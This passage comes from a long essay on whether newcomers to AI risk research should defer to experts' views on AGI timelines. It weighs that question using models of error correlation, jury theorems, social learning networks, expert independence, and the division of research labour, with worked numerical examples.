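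The objection is correct, and it rules out using the identity as a general argument for diversity. If every forecaster added a random number to her estimate, the group would disagree more, but the members' errors would on average grow slightly more than the disagreement did. Disagreement alone doesn't guarantee an accurate average, but accurate members do, because the average's squared error can't exceed the members' average squared error. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), a critique of related theorems about groups that solve problems, also argues that ability is indispensable. But the objection doesn't apply to the argument about cascades, which doesn't involve squared errors. In a cascade, a group loses accuracy because its members stop revealing what they know.

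### One hundred newcomers and one expert

To see what deference does to an average, one needs to know how strongly people's errors are correlated. Suppose n judges are equally accurate, each with error variance s², and nobody leans systematically in either direction. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is r, the error variance of their average is:

s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

When r is zero, the error variance is s²/n, which keeps shrinking as more judges join. When r is above zero, it never falls below rs², however many judges there are. If r is 0.1, for example, a million judges do no better than ten independent ones.

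Now take 100 newcomers like Leila, each with an error variance of 4, and suppose their errors are independent. The average of their independent impressions has an error variance of 4/100, or 0.04. An expert whose errors are unrelated to theirs has a variance of 1. The weighting formula tells each newcomer to put 80% of the weight on the expert and 20% on her own estimate. If they all follow it:

- one newcomer's error variance is 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8;
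- the error variance of the newcomers' average is 0.2² × 0.04 + 0.8² × 1, or about 0.64.

If a variance of 1 means a typical error of ten years, a newcomer who defers reduces her typical error from 20 years to about nine. But the typical error of the newcomers' average rises from two years to eight. Each of the 100 estimates now contains 80% of the expert's error, and averaging can't remove an error they all share. The correlation between any two newcomers' errors rises from zero to 0.8.

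The harm comes from deferring to the *same* expert. Suppose ten experts are equally good and make independent errors, and ten newcomers defer to each. One newcomer's variance is still 0.8, but the variance of their average is only about 0.07. So newcomers can keep the full benefit of deference with little loss of accuracy for the group, if they choose different experts and the experts haven't been copying one another.

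The result also depends on the newcomers' errors being independent of one another. If any two newcomers' errors have correlation r, and are still unrelated to the expert's, the variance of the group's average is 0.04 + 3.96r without deference and about 0.64 + 0.16r with it. When r is above about 0.16, deferring to the expert improves the group's average as well as each newcomer's estimate.

| What the 100 newcomers do | Error variance of one newcomer | Error variance of their average |
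| --- | --- | --- |
| Rely on themselves, with independent errors | 4 | 0.04 |
| Put 80% weight on one expert | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Put 80% weight on one of ten experts | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Rely on themselves, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 4 | 2.02 |
| Have errors correlated at 0.5 and put 80% weight on one expert | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A correlation of 0.16 is small. A bias shared by all the newcomers has the same effect, and if the expert's typical error is ten years, a bias of about eight years in either direction is enough. Todd's finding that the general public underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did makes such a bias plausible. Newcomers who share the public's expectations would improve their average by listening to the experts.

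The group benefits from the newcomers' independence only if someone collects their estimates and averages them. If the 100 newcomers never report their independent impressions, and each plans a career around her own date, then each relies on an estimate with an expected squared error of 4 instead of the average, which has an expected squared error of 0.04.

### When everyone reads the same material

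A newcomer who refuses to defer can still end up with the expert's mistakes. Suppose each of the 100 newcomers learns the subject from the same expert's writings, works through the arguments, and arrives at the expert's date plus or minus some misunderstanding of her own. All 100 would honestly call their dates independent impressions. The expert's error variance is 1 and the misunderstandings add 3, so each newcomer's variance is 4, as before. Averaging the 100 dates removes most of the error from misunderstandings but none of the expert's error. The average has a variance of 1.03, slightly worse than the 1 they would get by copying the expert.

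The same problem arises when people share evidence rather than a teacher. The majority vote of 101 newcomers illustrated the Condorcet jury theorem. If each member of a jury is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent given the truth, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* that real juries and many expert panels don't meet the independence condition.

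They imagine an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors have voted "not guilty". The observer would expect the eleventh juror to be wrong too, because ten mistakes in a row suggest that the evidence is misleading, and the eleventh juror has seen the same evidence. If the jurors' errors were independent, the first ten votes would give the observer no reason to expect this. Misleading evidence can also point to guilt. If an innocent person's hair has blown onto the crime scene, for example, a larger jury would only mean more people drawing the natural conclusion from it.

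In Dietrich and List's model, jurors' errors are independent given the evidence, which may itself be misleading. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to interpret the evidence in the best possible way, but its chance of being right approaches only the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. Suppose that chance is 90% and each juror interprets the evidence correctly 70% of the time. One juror is then right 66% of the time, 101 jurors are right about 90% of the time, and ten million jurors do no better. If guilt and innocence were initially equally likely, even a unanimous verdict from all ten million would justify only 90% confidence.

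Newcomers who take the same course on AI risk, then, can correct one another's misreadings by thinking separately, which raises their accuracy from 66% to 90% in the example. But they can't detect a misleading reading list unless somebody finds evidence that isn't on it, perhaps by running an experiment or talking to people who design computer chips. A newcomer who wants to help the field notice its mistakes may therefore do more good by learning something the others don't know than by thinking hard about what they have all read.

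### How much influence one person can have

In the example of the 100 newcomers, everyone listened to the expert once. In a real community, people keep talking, and the expert may listen to them too. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, study a model in which each person starts with an independent estimate with no systematic lean. In every round, she replaces it with a weighted average of the estimates of the people she listens to, possibly including her own. She always uses the same weights and never corrects for hearing the same information twice.

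Under mild conditions everybody ends up with the same estimate. It is a weighted average of the estimates they started with, and each person's weight in it is her *influence*. If Tᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j, the influences satisfy:

sⱼ = sum over all i of Tᵢⱼsᵢ

A person is influential if influential people trust her. Golub and Jackson call a growing society "wise" if its final estimate gets arbitrarily close to the truth. They prove that this happens if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the society grows. Otherwise that member's error stays in the final estimate, however many others join.

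One of their examples has a single leader. If every follower gives the leader's opinion 80% of the weight and her own 20%, while the leader keeps 80% and spreads 20% over all the followers, the leader's influence is 80% in a society of any size. The leader can reduce this to 50% by giving the followers 80% of the weight. The followers can't easily reduce it by giving the leader less weight. If each gives the leader only 10%, and the leader gives them 10% in return, the leader's influence is again 50%, and the group takes longer to agree.

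Influence can also be hard to see. In another example, people stand in a line, and each gives 80% of the weight to the person ahead and 20% to the person behind. The first person keeps 80% and gives 20% to the second. Only one other person listens to the first person directly, but in a long line the first person's influence is about 75%. A newcomer who gets her AI timeline from a friend, who got it from a colleague, may similarly depend on somebody she has never heard of. She also can't take reassurance from how quickly the group agreed, because Golub and Jackson show that both fast and slow agreement can be wise or unwise.

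Golub and Jackson conclude that too much attention to a small group of opinion leaders is bad for learning, "unless those individuals have information that dominates that of the rest of society". People who favour deference think AI risk is such an exception. The model can't show whether they are right, because Golub and Jackson assume that nobody's starting estimate is almost perfectly accurate and that everyone's errors are independent. If the followers share errors, a field could meet the condition for wisdom and still converge on a mistake.

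The model also assumes that everybody starts with an estimate, but many newcomers don't have one. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends it to societies in which some people have no opinion until they hear one. The final estimate may then reflect only a fraction of the information that people started with, even in networks that pass Golub and Jackson's test.

One critic of deference in effective altruism thinks that deferring leaves people uninformed. Someone who expects to adopt the experts' view anyway has little reason to look for new evidence, so less of it reaches the group. The critic also thinks that influential people gain more influence, because people often choose whom to trust by seeing whom others trust. In Golub and Jackson's terms, the weights would then shift over time towards whoever already has the most influence. People who defer also often copy beliefs that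 the expert doesn't hold, because they guess at the expert's opinion from public actions that may be partly for appearances. The field then shares an error that didn't come from anyone's reading of the evidence.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the critic doesn't measure how common they are. When a reader called deference "parasitic", the critic replied that the world is too complicated for people to do without it, and that they should learn which kinds do the most damage. Another reader proposed making deference explicitly temporary, with newcomers borrowing a view only until they have had time to form their own. That would limit the harm, provided they remember which views they borrowed.

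## The case for judging independently while believing the experts

A newcomer who remembers which views she borrowed can believe the experts and still report her own judgment. Leila can believe that 2036 is the best estimate for AGI and still tell the workshop that her own reading points to 2045. She keeps the accuracy she gained from the forecasters, and others in the field learn what she would have concluded without them. If enough people could do this, much of the conflict between individual and collective accuracy would go away.

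### Why anyone should think for themselves

In *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, Dellsén notes that on almost any question about the public world, a person can find somebody who is at least as likely to be right as she is, and that asking takes less time than working out the answer. If she only wants true beliefs, she seems to have no reason to evaluate the question herself. Huemer and Zagzebski accept that conclusion. Dellsén finds it unsatisfying because it doesn't explain why people think things through and admire others who do, so he looks for a benefit that would explain both.

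Understanding might be that benefit, since a person can't gain it just by being told something. Someone can be told how fast Covid-19 spreads and how epidemiologists divide a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, and still not see how these facts fit together. But a student can learn from a teacher how to derive the rate of spread from the other numbers without asking whether the teacher is right. Dellsén concludes that understanding takes mental effort but doesn't require a person to reach her own verdict. Leila could learn how a forecasting model uses growth in computing power to predict a date, and which assumptions change the date most, while leaving experts to judge whether those assumptions are true. She would then know which news should change her mind, which is what Matheson wanted for people who borrow beliefs.

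Another possible benefit of independent thinking is that it creates disagreement, and disagreement makes people look for more evidence, which brings the thinker closer to the truth. This idea draws on John Stuart Mill, who argued that people should expose their opinions to those who disagree. Dellsén doubts both steps. Suppose only two people in a community think for themselves, they disagree, and half of the others copy one while half copy the other. The community is as divided as it could be, although it contains only two independent opinions. If some of the copiers began to think for themselves, they might mostly reach the same answer, and disagreement would fall.

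Disagreement can also waste researchers' time. From the late nineteenth century until the 1920s, German vision researchers sided with either Hermann von Helmholtz, who thought people learn to see space, or Ewald Hering, who thought the ability is inborn. Neither camp took proposed compromises seriously, and the dispute faded only when Hering and his keenest followers reached the end of their careers. Dellsén thinks the dispute probably held the field back.

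These examples show that independence doesn't always produce disagreement and that disagreement doesn't always help. They don't show that disagreement usually fails to help, and Dellsén allows that disagreement and successful research may tend to go together. A newcomer could reasonably rely on such a tendency when deciding how to think. But the community with two leaders is a useful warning, because if half the people at a workshop say 2027 and the other half say 2050, the audience may be hearing only two opinions.

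Dellsén argues that independent thinking mainly benefits other people. Laypeople have to rely on what experts agree about, such as the 97% agreement among climate experts that human activity has contributed to global warming. If a few powerful scientists had proposed this and the thousands of others had all accepted it on their word, the others' agreement would give a layperson no extra reason to believe it, because they would have agreed even if the few had made a mistake. In fact, climate scientists have mostly evaluated the theory for themselves, often using different kinds of evidence. A scientist who does so may be no more likely to be right than if she had copied her colleagues, but her agreement gives everyone else more reason to believe the theory.

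### What an expert believes and what she reports

A trustworthy colleague's opinion is a reason to believe something, so an expert who judges independently might seem to be ignoring evidence. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén is willing to grant that such opinions are reasons for belief, along with Zagzebski's argument that it is inconsistent to trust only oneself. He avoids the problem with a distinction from the philosopher Jonathan Cohen. To *believe* something is to be disposed to feel that it is true. To *accept* it is to have a policy of treating it as given in a particular context. People have little control over what feels true to them, but they can choose which premises to work from in each setting.

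For example, a patient may ask a doctor for a second opinion. The doctor knows the first diagnosis, and if she respects the colleague who made it, it should affect what she believes. But the patient wants to know what the doctor would conclude from the symptoms and test results alone, so she sets the first diagnosis aside and reports her own, even if she thinks her colleague is probably right. Jurors have a similar duty to disregard hearsay when reaching a verdict, though it may affect what they privately believe.

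Dellsén uses the term *expert acceptance* for what a person treats as true when speaking as an individual expert. The person's beliefs can take account of everyone's opinions, but other experts should not *directly* influence her expert acceptance, other things being equal. Their arguments can still change what she accepts, as with an independent impression. This independence comes in degrees and can be limited to one topic. A marine biologist might judge for herself how salmon hatch in Iceland and take her colleagues' word on most other things.

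Leila's overall view, 2036, is a belief in this sense. If she were speaking as an expert, she would report her independent impression, 2045.

### A proof that independent agreement is more reliable

Dellsén also offers a proof. Two groups of experts consider whether a hypothesis, H, is true. He measures the dependence within each group as:

D = P(all accept H) / [P(first accepts H) × P(second accepts H) × …]

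D is 1 if the experts' verdicts are independent and higher if they tend to accept H together. One group has a lower D than the other, and he makes two assumptions:

1. Each expert in one group has a counterpart in the other who is equally likely to accept H.
2. If H is true, the two groups are equally likely to accept it unanimously.

Under the first assumption, the bottom of the fraction is the same for both groups, so the group with the lower D must be less likely to accept H unanimously. Bayes's theorem then gives:

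P(H | all accept H) = P(H) × P(all accept H | H) / P(all accept H)

P(H) is the same for both groups, and the second assumption makes P(all accept H | H) the same too. The groups differ only in the denominator, P(all accept H), which is smaller for the more independent group, so that group's agreement is better evidence that H is true.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, accepts the algebra but rejects the second assumption. The more dependent group agrees more often, and this extra agreement must occur when H is true, when H is false, or both. Dellsén assumes that the groups are equally likely to agree on H when it is true, which puts all the extra agreement in cases where H is false. Wright points out that one could just as well assume that they are equally likely to agree on H when it is false. All the extra agreement would then occur when H is true, and the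 more dependent group would be more reliable.

A small example shows the reversal. Suppose H has a 50% chance of being true, and every expert accepts it 70% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Four pairs of experts could then behave as follows:

| How the pair behaves | Both accept H if it is true | Both accept H if it is false | Chance that H is true if both accept it |
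| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They judge separately | 49% | 9% | 84% |
| They agree more often, but only on falsehoods | 49% | 25% | 66% |
| They agree more often, but only on truths | 65% | 9% | 88% |
| One copies the other half the time | 60% | 20% | 75% |

The pair with extra agreement on falsehoods and the pair with extra agreement on truths both have a D of 1.48, compared with 1.16 for the pair who judge separately. But the first pair is less reliable than the separate judges, and the second is more reliable. Differences in skill can't explain this, because all eight experts are equally accurate. A layperson therefore can't tell how far to trust the experts just from knowing how dependent they are.

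Dellsén told Wright that the proof is meant only for cases in which both groups already agree. Wright answered that this doesn't remove the problem, and the last column of the table, which covers only such cases, supports this. Dellsén also gives a weaker version of his second assumption. It lets the dependent group agree on truths more often, as long as the ratio between the two groups' values of D is greater than the ratio between their chances of agreeing on H when it is true. Wright finds much the same fault with this version.

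Wright is correct that the proof needs some claim about how the experts reason, but assuming that one copies the other provides one. When one expert copies the other half the time, the pair's chance of agreeing on H rises by about ten percentage points whether H is true or false. False agreement more than doubles, while true agreement grows by only about a fifth, so their agreement becomes less reliable. If one always copies the other, the pair's agreement is right 70% of the time, no better than one expert alone. Dellsén's general theorem therefore doesn't show what he wanted, but his conclusion holds in this example for the kind of dependence people worry about in newcomers.

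Persuasion between experts differs from deference. Wright imagines two experts, Iris and Jill, who each know things the other doesn't. By explaining their reasons to each other, they may be able to rule out alternatives to H that neither could have ruled out alone. Their verdicts then depend on each other, though neither has taken the other's word for anything. Their agreement may be more reliable because they talked. A field that wants independent judgment therefore has no reason to keep its members from talking to one another.

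### What independent experts add to a group

Wright replaces the proof with an account of how groups notice mistakes, a mechanism Wright calls *critical triangulation*. If Iris accepts H merely because Jill does, the group makes no use of what Iris knows, and she may know a reason to doubt H that Jill never thought of. Other things being equal, a group that examines a hypothesis from more relevant critical viewpoints is less likely to accept it in error. Independent experts examine it from more of these viewpoints, so they will less often agree on something false.

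This is weaker than Dellsén's conclusion that independent experts are more likely to be right when they agree. Suppose two panels each consider 100 claims. One panel agrees on ten claims, five true and five false. The other agrees on 70, 60 true and ten false. The first panel agrees on half as many falsehoods, but only 50% of the claims it agrees on are true, compared with 86% for the second. A layperson who hears only what the panels agree on should put more trust in the second.

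Dellsén's conclusion follows only if the extra viewpoints reduce false agreement by a larger proportion than they reduce agreement overall. Wright thinks this is plausible if the experts' viewpoints follow the truth better than average, but bases the case on the simpler claim. That claim is still useful where false agreement would be especially harmful, such as when a panel must decide whether an AI system is safe to release. It is less useful for a question like the date of AGI, where independent experts may never agree.

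The argument also requires the experts to know different things. Wright warns that people with the same training are likely to have similar viewpoints, even if they decide independently. For example, a macroeconomist from the US Federal Reserve, an experimental economist and a quantitative sociologist would cover more approaches to predicting a policy's effect on unemployment than three Federal Reserve macroeconomists would. Newcomers from other fields may already have an unusual viewpoint, which AI risk research loses if they defer about everything from the start.

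### Whether a newcomer counts as an expert

Dellsén's argument applies only to people whom others consult as experts. By "experts" he means people who are more reliable than average on a topic and whom others regard as such. He says that laypeople should defer, and that a reliable consensus would be pointless if they didn't. After six months of reading, Leila probably knows more about AI timelines than the average person, but others wouldn't regard her as an expert. Taken strictly, the argument gives her no reason to form an independent view.

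But someone at the workshop did ask for her timeline, and the others who heard her answer may have counted it as a separate opinion. If she had copied it, she would have misled them slightly, as the climate scientists would if they had all copied a few colleagues. She could avoid this by saying whom she was copying. Being asked therefore gives her a duty to be open about her sources, which is much easier than becoming an expert.

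She may also know a lot about some part of the question. Dellsén points out that everyone is an expert on something. If Leila used to design computer chips, she could judge the claims about chip production for herself and take the forecasters' word on the rest.

Practice is another reason for newcomers to judge independently. Dellsén says that this reason only postpones the question of why independent judgment is valuable, because the skill is worth having only if independent judgment is valuable later. But he has argued that it is valuable for experts to judge independently. Some newcomers will be experts in ten years, and they need to practise before people start consulting them.

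A recent dispute between philosophers bears on how far non-experts should challenge experts. In his book *Bad Beliefs*, Neil Levy argued that people who defer to the authorities in their community are usually rational, even when those authorities mislead them about issues like climate change. In *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, Simpson and Handfield (2025) objected that Levy had conflated what it is rational for a person to believe with what helps a group succeed.

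Simpson and Handfield described a doomsday cult member whose leader explains away a failed prophecy and predicts that the world will end a year later instead. The member may not be able to check the leader's astronomy but can see that the story doesn't make sense. They think a healthy community needs a mixture of deference and questioning. They also considered whether critical thinkers might be "irrational martyrs", who sacrifice the accuracy of their own beliefs for everyone else's benefit. They argued that Levy couldn't say this without separating the two questions again.

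In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, Levy (2025) replied that he had never equated being rational with reaching the truth. Expert testimony is evidence, so it is rational to respond to it, even though evidence is sometimes misleading. For most of human history, people were probably rational to believe medical authorities, though this often brought them no closer to the truth about which treatments worked. Levy also denied defending uncritical deference, because people automatically consider whether a speaker is competent and honest and whether the claim is plausible. He agreed that groups benefit from a mixture of strategies, but he wrote that "Good dissent is local dissent" and wanted people to limit their dissent to subjects they know well.

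Levy thinks that, outside those subjects, a person who believes she has found an error in what the experts say should usually conclude that she is the one who is mistaken. Climate sceptics, for example, accuse scientists of covering up a failed prediction by saying "climate change" instead of "global warming". To the sceptics, the change of term looks much like what the cult leader did.

The two sides still disagree about how well non-experts can spot an expert's mistake, but neither holds that what is rational for a person is always best for the group. Separating belief from acceptance also means that people can think critically for the group's benefit without making their own beliefs less accurate. Leila can raise an objection to the forecasters' reasoning while still believing that they are probably right, although doing so takes some time and may embarrass her. If she follows Levy's advice,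 she will take the objection to someone with more expertise before deciding that she has found an error.

### Saying which view one is reporting

People who work on AI risk have proposed several ways to put this into practice. The writer who listed four grounds for trusting somebody also thinks that people should generally give their own view, without deference, even if this makes what they say less accurate on average. The writer argues that listeners learn much more this way, and that if everyone keeps adjusting to everyone else, fewer new ideas appear, information cascades form, and people end up with vaguer versions of beliefs that somebody else worked out.

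The earlier example, in which the expert's typical error is ten years and each newcomer's is twenty, can show how much listeners gain. Suppose all the errors are independent, and a listener who already knows the expert's date hears from ten newcomers.

- If the newcomers report their independent impressions and the listener weights everything correctly, his typical error is about five years.
- If each newcomer reports a blend of 80% the expert's date and 20% her own, and the listener mistakes these for independent estimates, his typical error is about eight years. He will believe that it is less than three, because he has counted the expert eleven times without knowing it.

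But the rule makes things worse for someone who hears from only one newcomer, because her blended estimate has less than half the typical error of her independent impression. That impression is more useful to colleagues who already know what the experts think. A journalist or civil servant who wants a single best estimate should get the blended one. The doctor's patient asked for a second opinion, so it doesn't mislead him, but someone who asks Leila for her timeline may not realise that she has two answers.

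Clarke's request in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* avoids this problem by letting people give either kind of answer as long as they say which it is. In one of Clarke's sample answers, the speaker says they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into a published forecasting framework and got a median of 2030, but don't know whether they agree with all the framework's assumptions. A listener can then tell which parts of the estimate are the speaker's own. Clarke also wants people who ask for a timeline to ask how the other person arrived at it.

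A commenter on Clarke's post had tried this. In 2018, more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI was about to reach a certain milestone, citing a lot of smart people they trusted. A couple of those smart people told the commenter they had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind. AI did reach the milestone about a year later, so copying hadn't made anybody's forecast worse. But the forecasts apparently rested on very few sources, which is the pattern Clarke suspected.

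Information about sources can also go out of date. In another of Clarke's sample answers, the respondent defers to a forecaster because she seems to have thought about timelines the most. The forecaster has since written that she now defers heavily to engineers with more hands-on experience of advanced AI. People who still name her as their source may be relying on those engineers without knowing it.

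Some forecasters report probabilities between their independent judgment and what they believe after deferring to others. One gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development in less than two and a half years, and 50% in less than five. To avoid starting cascades, this forecaster usually states probabilities somewhat closer to their independent judgment. Taking full account of other people's views would make the median date later and the range of dates wider, but the forecaster thinks the difference is small. If it were large, the reported number would be hard to use, because a listener couldn't tell how much deference it included. Giving separate numbers with and without deference would be clearer.

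One person who puts the risk from AI at around 5% finds specialists' arguments fairly persuasive, but lowers the resulting probability because of general doubts about such arguments. This person worries that specialists who expect listeners to quietly discount their numbers will be tempted to give more extreme ones, so that listeners end up where the specialists want them. A specialist who gives two numbers, one of which already allows for other people's doubts, has less need to exaggerate and gives listeners less reason to apply their own discount.

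### Whether people can keep two views

A commenter on Clarke's post warned that the two views "bleed into each other over time". The forecaster who reports numbers between the two also finds them hard to separate after talking with so many people. The doctor in Dellsén's example has an easier task, because she has only one diagnosis to set aside and has test results to look at. Leila has spent six months reading people who expect AGI soon. Because acceptance is voluntary, she can choose to report her independent impression, but that won't tell her what she would have thought if she had never heard their dates. Her estimate of 2045 may already be a few years earlier than it would have been.

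A little influence from the expert does little harm, however. Suppose 100 newcomers report impressions they believe are independent, but each report is 20% the expert's date and 80% the newcomer's own. The typical error of their average is then 2.6 years, compared with two years if the impressions were fully independent and eight if the newcomers reported their overall views. If the expert's date makes up 50% of each report, the error is about five years. This fits Dellsén's view that even a little independence is worth having. A newcomer can limit the expert's influence by writing down an estimate before she asks anyone else, although later revisions will be harder to keep independent.

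People may also form a view and never act on it. A commenter on the writer's rule suggested arguing from one's own view but at least partly allowing for other people's views when acting. Leila would then defend 2045 in discussion while planning her career around 2036. This preserves the diversity of the field's forecasts but not of its research. If 100 newcomers each honestly describe a different idea for a project but then all join the project that experts rank highest, their different ideas don't lead to different research.

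Cohen's idea of acceptance could extend to research, because a scientist can treat an unlikely hypothesis as true while she works on it. But Dellsén applies it only to what people say as experts. Testing an idea may take years, far longer than reporting it. The researcher who ranked motivation as the best reason for forming one's own view would expect people to work less hard on an idea they think is wrong. They may even put less care into forming their own view if they know they won't act on it. Keeping two views therefore works better for forecasts and criticism than for choosing projects and careers.

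Finally, keeping two views can't correct the mistakes newcomers share from reading the same material. The same commenter pointed out that a community also influences which counterarguments its members look for, their starting assumptions and how they weigh evidence. Another person, commenting on Clarke's post, suggested that newcomers ask how they came to be in a conversation about AI risk. Someone who went looking for experts on rapid AI progress will mostly hear from people who expect it.

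Communities can also share a habit of rejecting certain outsiders, which another of Clarke's readers called "anti-deference". If the AI critic Gary Marcus argues that current methods can't lead to AGI, and nobody in AI safety takes him seriously, people there may react by expecting AGI even sooner. They may also ignore entire fields that are useful, such as cognitive science and the history of technology. Asking people whom they defer to wouldn't reveal this, because they don't think they are deferring to anyone. Wright's advice to include people with different training helps more here, since a historian of technology and a chip designer are less likely to have started from the same assumptions.

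## The case for dividing a field into explorers and followers

People who keep two views can still all work on the same project, so a fourth position covers what people work on as well as what they say. The researcher who almost gave up on AI safety after hearing that newcomers must think for themselves imagines ten good AI safety researchers, each with a different idea of which research will help. The most accurate view is that each has a 10% chance of being right. But a newcomer who divided her time equally between the ten research programmes would get little done on any of them. The researcher thinks the newcomer would do far better to pick one of the ten at random, adopt that person's views completely and start work, even if only one of the ten is right.

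Research involves many small decisions, such as which experiment to run next, and people make them better when they have a clear idea of what is going on. A newcomer can borrow that idea from a mentor, deferring almost completely in her daily work while believing that the mentor is probably wrong. She still gives other people's opinions a lot of weight when she makes big decisions.

Suppose ten newcomers each choose a mentor. If they all choose the same famous one, there is a 90% chance that none of them works on the right programme. If each picks at random, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If they agree to each take a different programme, one of them is certain to work on the right one. In all three cases, an average of one newcomer works on the right programme, so spreading out helps only if the first person to join a programme achieves more than the tenth.

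The researcher wants nearly everyone with an idea for an AI safety research programme to get funding and enough staff, even people whose ideas the researcher thinks are bad. Newcomers can help by joining the programme that best suits their skills and deferring to the person who runs it. Because their skills differ, they will spread across programmes without having to disagree about anything.

### When everyone agrees which method is better

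The ten programmes were equally promising, so no newcomer gave anything up by choosing an unpopular one. Kitcher (1990) considers a harder case in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. Some chemists want to discover the structure of a very important molecule, either by using X-ray crystallography or by guessing at structures and building models of them. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to succeed, so every chemist uses it, but only model-building would have worked.

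Kitcher asks how a ruler who could give the chemists orders would divide them. Let p₁ be the chance that crystallography would succeed with unlimited staff, p₂ the same chance for model-building, and k a measure of how much difference each extra person makes. With n people, method i succeeds with probability:

pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

Each new person therefore adds less than the one before. If there are N chemists, and the two methods can't both succeed, the best number to put on crystallography is:

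n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 20 chemists, p₁ is 60%, p₂ is 30% and k is 0.2. If they all use crystallography, they have a 58.9% chance of finding the structure. The formula gives n = 11.7, and putting 12 chemists on crystallography and eight on model-building raises the chance to 78.5%. All 20 can still believe that crystallography is twice as promising. But a group of only four chemists should all use crystallography, because the fourth would still add more there than the first would add to model-building. A very small field may therefore be right to concentrate on one approach.

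In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on Alfred Wegener's theory that continents drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they persisted, even if the evidence at the time made their choice unreasonable.

Kitcher thinks it isn't enough to say that scientists should believe the more likely theory but needn't all pursue it. He argues that a scientist who wants only to hold true beliefs herself has no reason to pursue the less likely theory, since it is probably false. Pursuing it makes sense only if she cares about what the whole community will learn.

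Ambition can have the same effect as concern for the community. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being that person. If all 20 chemists use crystallography, each has about a 2.9% chance of winning, but the first to switch to model-building would have a 5.4% chance. Chemists keep switching until 15 use crystallography and five build models. The community's chance of success is then 76.0%, nearly as high as under the best possible plan.

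This no longer works if a method needs a team. Suppose each method reaches its full chance of success with six people but makes little progress with one. Under another of Kitcher's formulas, a chemist who leaves crystallography by herself has a 2.2% chance of the prize, compared with 3% if she stays. If two leave together, each has a 3.9% chance. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help because they can move several people at once. Similarly, a neglected programme in AI risk may need a small group to start it, and a newcomer who joins it alone may achieve almost nothing.

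Kitcher assumes that people can recognise a correct answer. Some AI safety research meets this condition. For example, researchers can test whether a monitoring system catches an AI model instructed to sabotage a task. But nobody can award a prize for preventing a catastrophe, because it might never have happened anyway. Without such a prize, researchers depend more on what their colleagues currently think of their work, which may push them towards popular programmes. According to one critique, the usual conclusions of models like Kitcher's about the division of labour don't hold when scientists judge results by several different standards.

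Another of Kitcher's calculations shows how scarce feedback affects the choice. Two rival theories have probabilities q₁ and q₂, which add up to 1, and q₁ is slightly higher. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community divides, it has a chance p of settling the question. It gains u₂, which is less than u₁, if it does so and nothing if it doesn't. Dividing is better when:

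p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Suppose the two theories have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and u₂ is half of u₁. The community should divide only if it has more than a 40% chance of settling the question. Scarce feedback lowers that chance, and if AGI is close, u₂ is lower because a late answer is worth less. Both make it better to concentrate. But scarce feedback also makes it harder to tell which theory is likelier, and if the probabilities are 52% and 48%, the threshold for dividing falls to 8%. The case for dividing is therefore strongest when experts can barely tell which theory is likelier but a few years of work might settle the question.

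### What recruits teach an organisation

Kitcher's ruler already knows how promising each method is, but in March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), nobody starts with any reliable knowledge. *Exploration* means trying uncertain options to learn about them, and *exploitation* means using the option that currently looks best. March argues that organisations tend to explore too little because exploitation brings quicker and more certain rewards, and because practice at one activity makes the alternatives look worse.

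To study how this happens, March simulated an organisation with 50 members and a "code", its shared beliefs about how the world works. For AI risk, the code might be the standard reading list and the opinions that most people treat as settled. The simulation works as follows:

1. Reality consists of 30 facts, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. On each fact, a member starts by believing +1, believing −1 or having no opinion, with equal probability. The code starts with no opinions.
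3. In each round, members learn from the code. Wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a member's, she adopts it with probability p₁.
4. The code also learns from the members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with it about a fact, it changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where k is the number who disagree minus the number who don't.

For example, suppose eight members have more correct beliefs than the code does. If five of them differ from the code on a fact and the other three don't, k is 5 − 3 = 2, and when p₂ is 0.5, the code has a 75% chance of changing.

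Nobody in the simulation observes reality. Members improve only by copying the code, which is updated only from the beliefs of better-informed members, including their mistaken ones. Eventually all the members' beliefs match the code, and learning stops.

March found that the organisation ended up with more knowledge when its members learned slowly from the code, and with the most by far when the code also learned quickly from them. A member gains from copying the code because it is more accurate than the average member. But the code can learn only from members who disagree with it, so each member who copies it leaves one fewer person to correct it.

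Suppose the code adopts a wrong answer on one fact. At the start, about 17 of the 50 members have the right answer. If p₁ is 0.9, fewer than two of them still have it after one round, and probably none after two. If p₁ is 0.1, about ten still have it after five rounds, which leaves much more time for the code to be corrected.

March also mixed fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) with slow learners (p₁ = 0.1). A mixed organisation ended up knowing more than a uniform one with the same average learning rate. Before everyone's beliefs converged, slow learners contributed more than their share of the improvement, but the benefit went disproportionately to fast learners. As in Rich and Liu's urn puzzle, individuals did worse by doing what helped the group, so no member had any reason to volunteer to learn slowly.

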